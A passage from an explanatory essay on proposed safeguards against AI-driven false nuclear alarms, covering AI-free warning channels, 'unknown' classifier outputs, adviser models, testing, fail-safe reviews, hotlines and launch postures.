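Schwartz and Horowitz themselves warn that computers malfunction, citing the automated flight-control system involved in two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They add that hackers might try to start a war or disable a country's ability to retaliate, and that a system trained on data could be harder to understand than Perimeter, which follows fixed rules. For these reasons they expect most leaders to avoid automating nuclear use, and they urge NATO countries not to do it.

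A state would also struggle to prove that it had automated anything. It probably wouldn't show its adversary the code, because doing so might reveal a weakness. It would also have an incentive to claim a system it didn't have, since an automated threat could bring advantages. Schwartz and Horowitz answer that public statements put a leader's reputation at stake and that intelligence agencies may find evidence either way. Adversaries might also give way to a claim they only half believed. But if a bluff works nearly as well as a real system, a rational leader has little reason to risk building one.

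Schwartz and Horowitz recommend making nuclear forces more secure, because leaders who are confident that their forces could survive a first strike would have less reason for defensive automation. They also propose a treaty banning automated launch, with each party writing the ban into its own law. They concede that compliance would be very hard and perhaps impossible to verify, but argue that cheating would have more serious consequences after a formal promise. Unlike the Biden and Xi statement, the treaty would be binding. But if it banned only automated launch, it would still allow a president to order a strike based on an AI-filtered false alarm.

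## Safeguards that do not depend on the last human check

Promising to keep humans in control does not help a president or officer recognise a false but convincing warning. Several writers therefore propose safeguards that would act earlier, in the warning software, or give leaders outside evidence and more time.

### A warning channel without AI

In June 1980 Strategic Air Command could check NORAD's false warning quickly because it had its own lines from the satellites and a radar. Crews could check an AI model in a similar way if sensor data also reached them through conventional software with fixed rules. If the model reported a missile that did not exist, or stopped working, they could still see what the sensors had recorded. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) asks for warning systems that still function when the AI fails and for independent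 sources against which leaders can check it. The think tank CNAS (2025) lists AI becoming a single point of failure among the main factors that affect nuclear risk.

The second route does not help if the sensor's data is misleading. Sunlight that the model mistakes for a launch may also mislead the conventional software, because both use data from the same satellite. Splitting the channels by sensor would be safer, for example with AI on the infrared data and conventional software on the radar data, because a flaw in the model could not then make the two agree. Higgins also suggests using several models trained on different data. That would limit the damage from one bad dataset, but developers have only simulations of a nuclear attack to train them on, so the models might share the same wrong assumptions.

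The main drawback is extra work. If Northrop Grumman's filter removes 80% of false tracks, a channel without it shows five times as many false tracks, and crews have to stay practised at reading them. The military also has to maintain two sets of software.

No nuclear-armed state has publicly promised to keep such a channel, and it would be hard to certify one as free of AI. The Federation of American Scientists writes that simpler forms of AI are already used in early-warning sensors. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worries more about indirect influence, because leaders may rely on an intelligence report without knowing that AI shaped it.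 He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

### Letting a model answer "unknown"

The classifier in the balloon example gave 91% to "cruise missile" whether its raw scores were 3, 0 and 0 or −7, −10 and −10. One remedy is to check how large the raw scores are, as well as how much they differ:

ln(e³ + e⁰ + e⁰) ≈ 3.1

ln(e⁻⁷ + e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹⁰) ≈ −6.9

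If engineers set a threshold of 0, the software reports "cruise missile" in the first case and "unknown" in the second.

An "unknown" label protects against unfamiliar objects but not false data that look familiar. It would not have helped with the balloon, whose wrong speed gave it high raw scores, and probably not with the simulated attack of November 1979.

The "unknown" label also creates work. If the model applied it to 5% of 3,000 potential incidents a month (illustrative figures), staff would have five a day to resolve. In a real attack with a new type of missile, the model might label every track "unknown", so crews would have to treat those tracks as unresolved, not harmless. Northrop's filter comes close to this approach because it marks doubtful tracks but leaves them on the display. A confidence score, which the Defense Innovation Unit requires from bidders, is a weaker safeguard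 because a model can be confident about an object unlike any in its training data.

### AI that may only question an alarm

Sankaran proposes an AI adviser that looks for evidence that an alert is false. A stricter rule would give AI only this job and leave conventional software to raise alarms, so that a flaw in the model could not itself raise a false alarm.

Sankaran argues that AI would make already fast warning systems only slightly faster, and that leaders lack help with a different problem, the fear of starting a war by mistake. Sankaran cites Leonard Perroots, an American general who recommended against raising readiness when parts of the Soviet forces went on unusual alert during the 1983 Able Archer exercise. A presidential advisory board later called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". An AI adviser might supply the information Perroots lacked.

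Suppose the adviser objects to 90% of false alarms and 5% of real ones, and that its errors are unrelated to the sensors' errors. In the earlier example, an alarm from two sensors that share 1% of their false alarms had a 9% chance of being real. If the adviser objects, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If it doesn't object, the chance rises to about 48%, because it would have objected to most false alarms. Even an adviser that can only question alarms therefore makes some of them more convincing. An adviser that examined only the processed display in November 1979 might have found nothing wrong with the simulated attack, and officers would have had more reason to believe the attack was real.

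The adviser could also persuade leaders to dismiss a real attack. At these rates it would dispute the warning in one real attack out of 20, and an enemy could raise that share by imitating a well-known false alarm, for instance by firing only a few missiles first. A state whose submarines would survive could still retaliate, but one without survivable forces might lose the ability to respond, so it would have good reason to refuse the adviser.

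The danger is smaller if the adviser reports a checkable fact, such as a missing radar track, instead of a verdict. An officer could then confirm that the radar is working, and the objection would no longer apply once the radar detected something. No state has disclosed using such an adviser.

### Testing on past alarms and invented ones

Sankaran would use past false alerts to train the adviser and to build benchmarks for checking new alerts. A test made up only of false alerts would be a poor one, because a program that called every alarm false would get a perfect score. Testers also need real launches and simulated attacks for which the right answer is to raise the alarm.

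There are also too few past cases to test a program well. If the seven alarms from 1960 to 1995 were a random sample of possible false alarms, a program that handled all seven correctly might still fail on up to 35% of others, at 95% confidence. To show a failure rate below 1% at the same confidence, it would have to handle about 300 different cases without a mistake. Testers would have to invent most of these, and the causes would have to vary, because a thousand versions of sunlight on clouds would test little more than one version does. Other causes could include a faulty clock, a message with wrong digits, or a research rocket whose launch notice was lost.

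Tests also need to run on separate computers, because they can cause false alarms, as one did at NORAD in November 1979. Shanahan adds that exercises are crucial but insufficient, because no current simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a risk-assessment framework that would make testing standard for AI in American nuclear systems. Assessors would measure how often a model produces false statements in realistic conditions and how well operators supervise it. They would also simulate attacks on the model and its operators together. Five defence and energy bodies would write the framework, and the Pentagon's chief AI office and Strategic Command would apply it. The AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which endorses military requirements for nuclear forces.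 There they could raise problems before officials commit to a design.

The proposal is sensible, but it does not say what standard a tool must meet to pass, and Strategic Command would be assessing tools that it wants to use. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has adopted the proposal.

### Limits set by the consequences of failure

The framework would apply the strictest oversight where a failure could lead to escalation, much as civil regulators do for reactors. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) gives six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. The table applies them to three uses. Lin treats predictive maintenance as a low-stakes use, but the other judgements are inferences.

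| Lin's condition | Predicting which radar part will fail | Filtering false tracks | Judging whether an attack is under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Usually | No | No |
| Companies do something similar | Yes | Partly | No |
| People have time to review the output | Days | Seconds or minutes | Minutes |
| Testers can check the output against a known answer | Yes | For most launches | Only in simulations |
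| The system works without the AI | Yes | If the original tracks stay visible | If there is a channel without AI |
| Someone can contain a failure | Yes | Partly, with another sensor | Only by waiting |

Lin considers a use of AI more advisable the more of the conditions it meets, but warns against combining them into one score because they measure different things. A military that followed this advice would welcome AI in maintenance, accept a track filter with safeguards, and keep AI out of the final assessment. It would give up some benefits, including the chance that a model combining several sensors would detect an attack that each sensor alone would miss.

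No nuclear-armed state has published limits of this kind. Kimball proposes that governments keep warning software physically disconnected from launch authority and not use AI to select nuclear targets, but neither limit would stop a false report from reaching a president.

### The Firebreaks project

Kimball's organisation, the Arms Control Association, is working on more specific limits with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network. According to the network's *Firebreaks* page, the partners plan to list possible policies, test them in tabletop exercises for the United States, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the policies would work there.

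The project appears to have published no results by early December 2026. Kimball credits its coordinator, Xiaodon Liang, with informing his July proposals, so those proposals may indicate the project's direction. Exercises could show, for example, whether officers would switch off a safeguard that slowed them down.

### Fail-safe reviews

In 1958 the US Air Force described a "Fail Safe" procedure under which bombers could take off on a warning but would not continue to their targets without a further order. If the warning was false or the radio failed, they turned back. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, traces the nuclear use of "fail safe" to this procedure. The term now covers any safeguard against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use, such as coded locks on weapons and the rule that no one can launch them alone.

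A fail-safe review examines whether these safeguards still work. The United States has carried out two comprehensive reviews of this kind and is the only country known to have done so. Andreasen (2024) reports in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* that the first review produced more than 50 steps in 1992. Few of them are public, but Berghofer reports that one led the Navy to add coded control devices to its Trident submarine missiles in the late 1990s.

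Congress ordered the second fail-safe review in the defence act for 2022, citing new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare. The review ended in 2024. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington group that had lobbied for it, says in *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* that Congress has been briefed. In October 2025, Berghofer had assumed that Congress had not been briefed, and noted that the Trump administration had said nothing publicly about carrying out the findings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the review concluded about AI, if anything.

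In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) called on every nuclear-armed state to conduct a new generation of fail-safe reviews that cover AI. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgment remains central. AI may undermine all three assumptions. Reviewers would also have to look beyond the command system, because AI in intelligence analysis or cyber operations can affect how leaders interpret a warning. They would need expertise in both AI and nuclear operations, which few people have, since AI developers generally do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI.

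This is the most practical of the proposals because a government can begin without anyone else's agreement. But three decades passed between the American reviews, and developers may retrain a model every few months, so a review would have to set rules for approving each new version.

Britain prefers continuous checks to an American-style independent review, which its officials opposed because it might be redundant. They told the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) that an in-house group constantly reviews the country's nuclear system and that the United States checks the arrangements every year, according to NTI's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025). France's defence code separates the people who secure the weapons from those who would carry out an order. NTI and its partners have also held workshops in China, India and Pakistan, but none of these countries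 has announced a review. In February 2026, 75 senior figures asked all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*.

### Launch notices, hotlines and shared data

Each of these safeguards works inside one country, but another country can often explain a strange signal faster than any software can. The United States and Russia agreed on several ways to exchange such explanations, and the ones that have survived are mostly the oldest.

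| Measure | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Direct messages between the two leaderships | The Kremlin's spokesman said in November 2024 that it was not then in use |
| Accident agreement, 1971 | Immediate notice of unidentified objects on warning systems if they could lead to nuclear war | No expiry date |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | At least 24 hours' notice of long-range and submarine-launched ballistic missile launches | No expiry date; Russia said in 2023 that it would keep sending notices |
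| Joint warning centre, 2000 | American and Russian officers sharing launch data in Moscow | Never opened |
| New START, 2010 | Limits on long-range forces, with inspections and data exchanges | Russia suspended its part in 2023; expired in February 2026 |

A launch notice can prevent a false alarm only if it reaches the crew, and Norway's did not in 1995. Software could check each detection against a list of announced launches, a task that needs no AI. It should treat a missile as an announced launch only if the time, place and path all match, since an attacker could announce a test as cover.

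Shared warning data would let a Russian officer see that American satellites had detected no launch. The two countries tried this briefly around New Year 2000, when Russian officers joined Americans in Colorado in case the date change caused computer errors. Shared data would help most if a third country launched something. They would be weak evidence against an American attack, because the United States could falsify them if it were planning one.

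Hotlines cost little but work only if someone answers. After the United States shot down the Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defense secretary, according to the Pentagon. The two countries have no launch notification agreement like the 1988 one between the United States and the Soviet Union, though China gave Washington some notice before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement does not cover cruise missiles. India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022 and took two days to acknowledge the mistake publicly.

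### Slower launch postures

Keeping nuclear weapons on lower alert gives every other safeguard more time to work. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off round-the-clock alert, so their crews no longer waited beside armed aircraft for a warning. The silo-based missiles stayed ready to launch within minutes. The Cipher Brief reported that the defence bill for fiscal year 2022 barred the Pentagon from lowering the missiles' alert level.

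Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Lin points out that a country without silo-based missiles would not need to launch them on a warning, but takes no position on whether to scrap them. Moving away from prompt retaliation or scrapping silo-based missiles would reduce the harm from all false alarms, whether or not they involve AI. But an enemy might then destroy more of a country's nuclear force, or its leadership, before the country could respond.

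### Secrecy, verification and speed

Governments object that openness about safeguards would help an enemy defeat them. This is a good reason to hide a model's code and error rates, but not to hide whether anyone independent has examined the model. The American reviewers had access to classified information without belonging to the nuclear forces, and France describes its arrangements publicly, but British ministers cannot discuss their review system even with Parliament.

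Lin raises a different objection, that no international limit on AI in nuclear command could be verified, even with intrusive inspections. Inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running, and a determined state could disguise that code. But a country benefits from reducing its own false alarms even if it cannot verify that its rivals are doing the same, so it still has reason to adopt reviews, tests and an AI-free channel. This only partly answers the objection, because those steps do not reduce a rival's false alarms.

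Commanders may also fear that extra checks will use up the time AI saves. Higgins replies that AI should give leaders more time to decide rather than hurry them. If software shortens the first assessment by two minutes, the crew could spend those minutes waiting for a radar report. That works for a land-based missile, but the radar report on a missile from a nearby submarine may still arrive too late. In that case, only the ability to retaliate after the warheads land gives the president more time.
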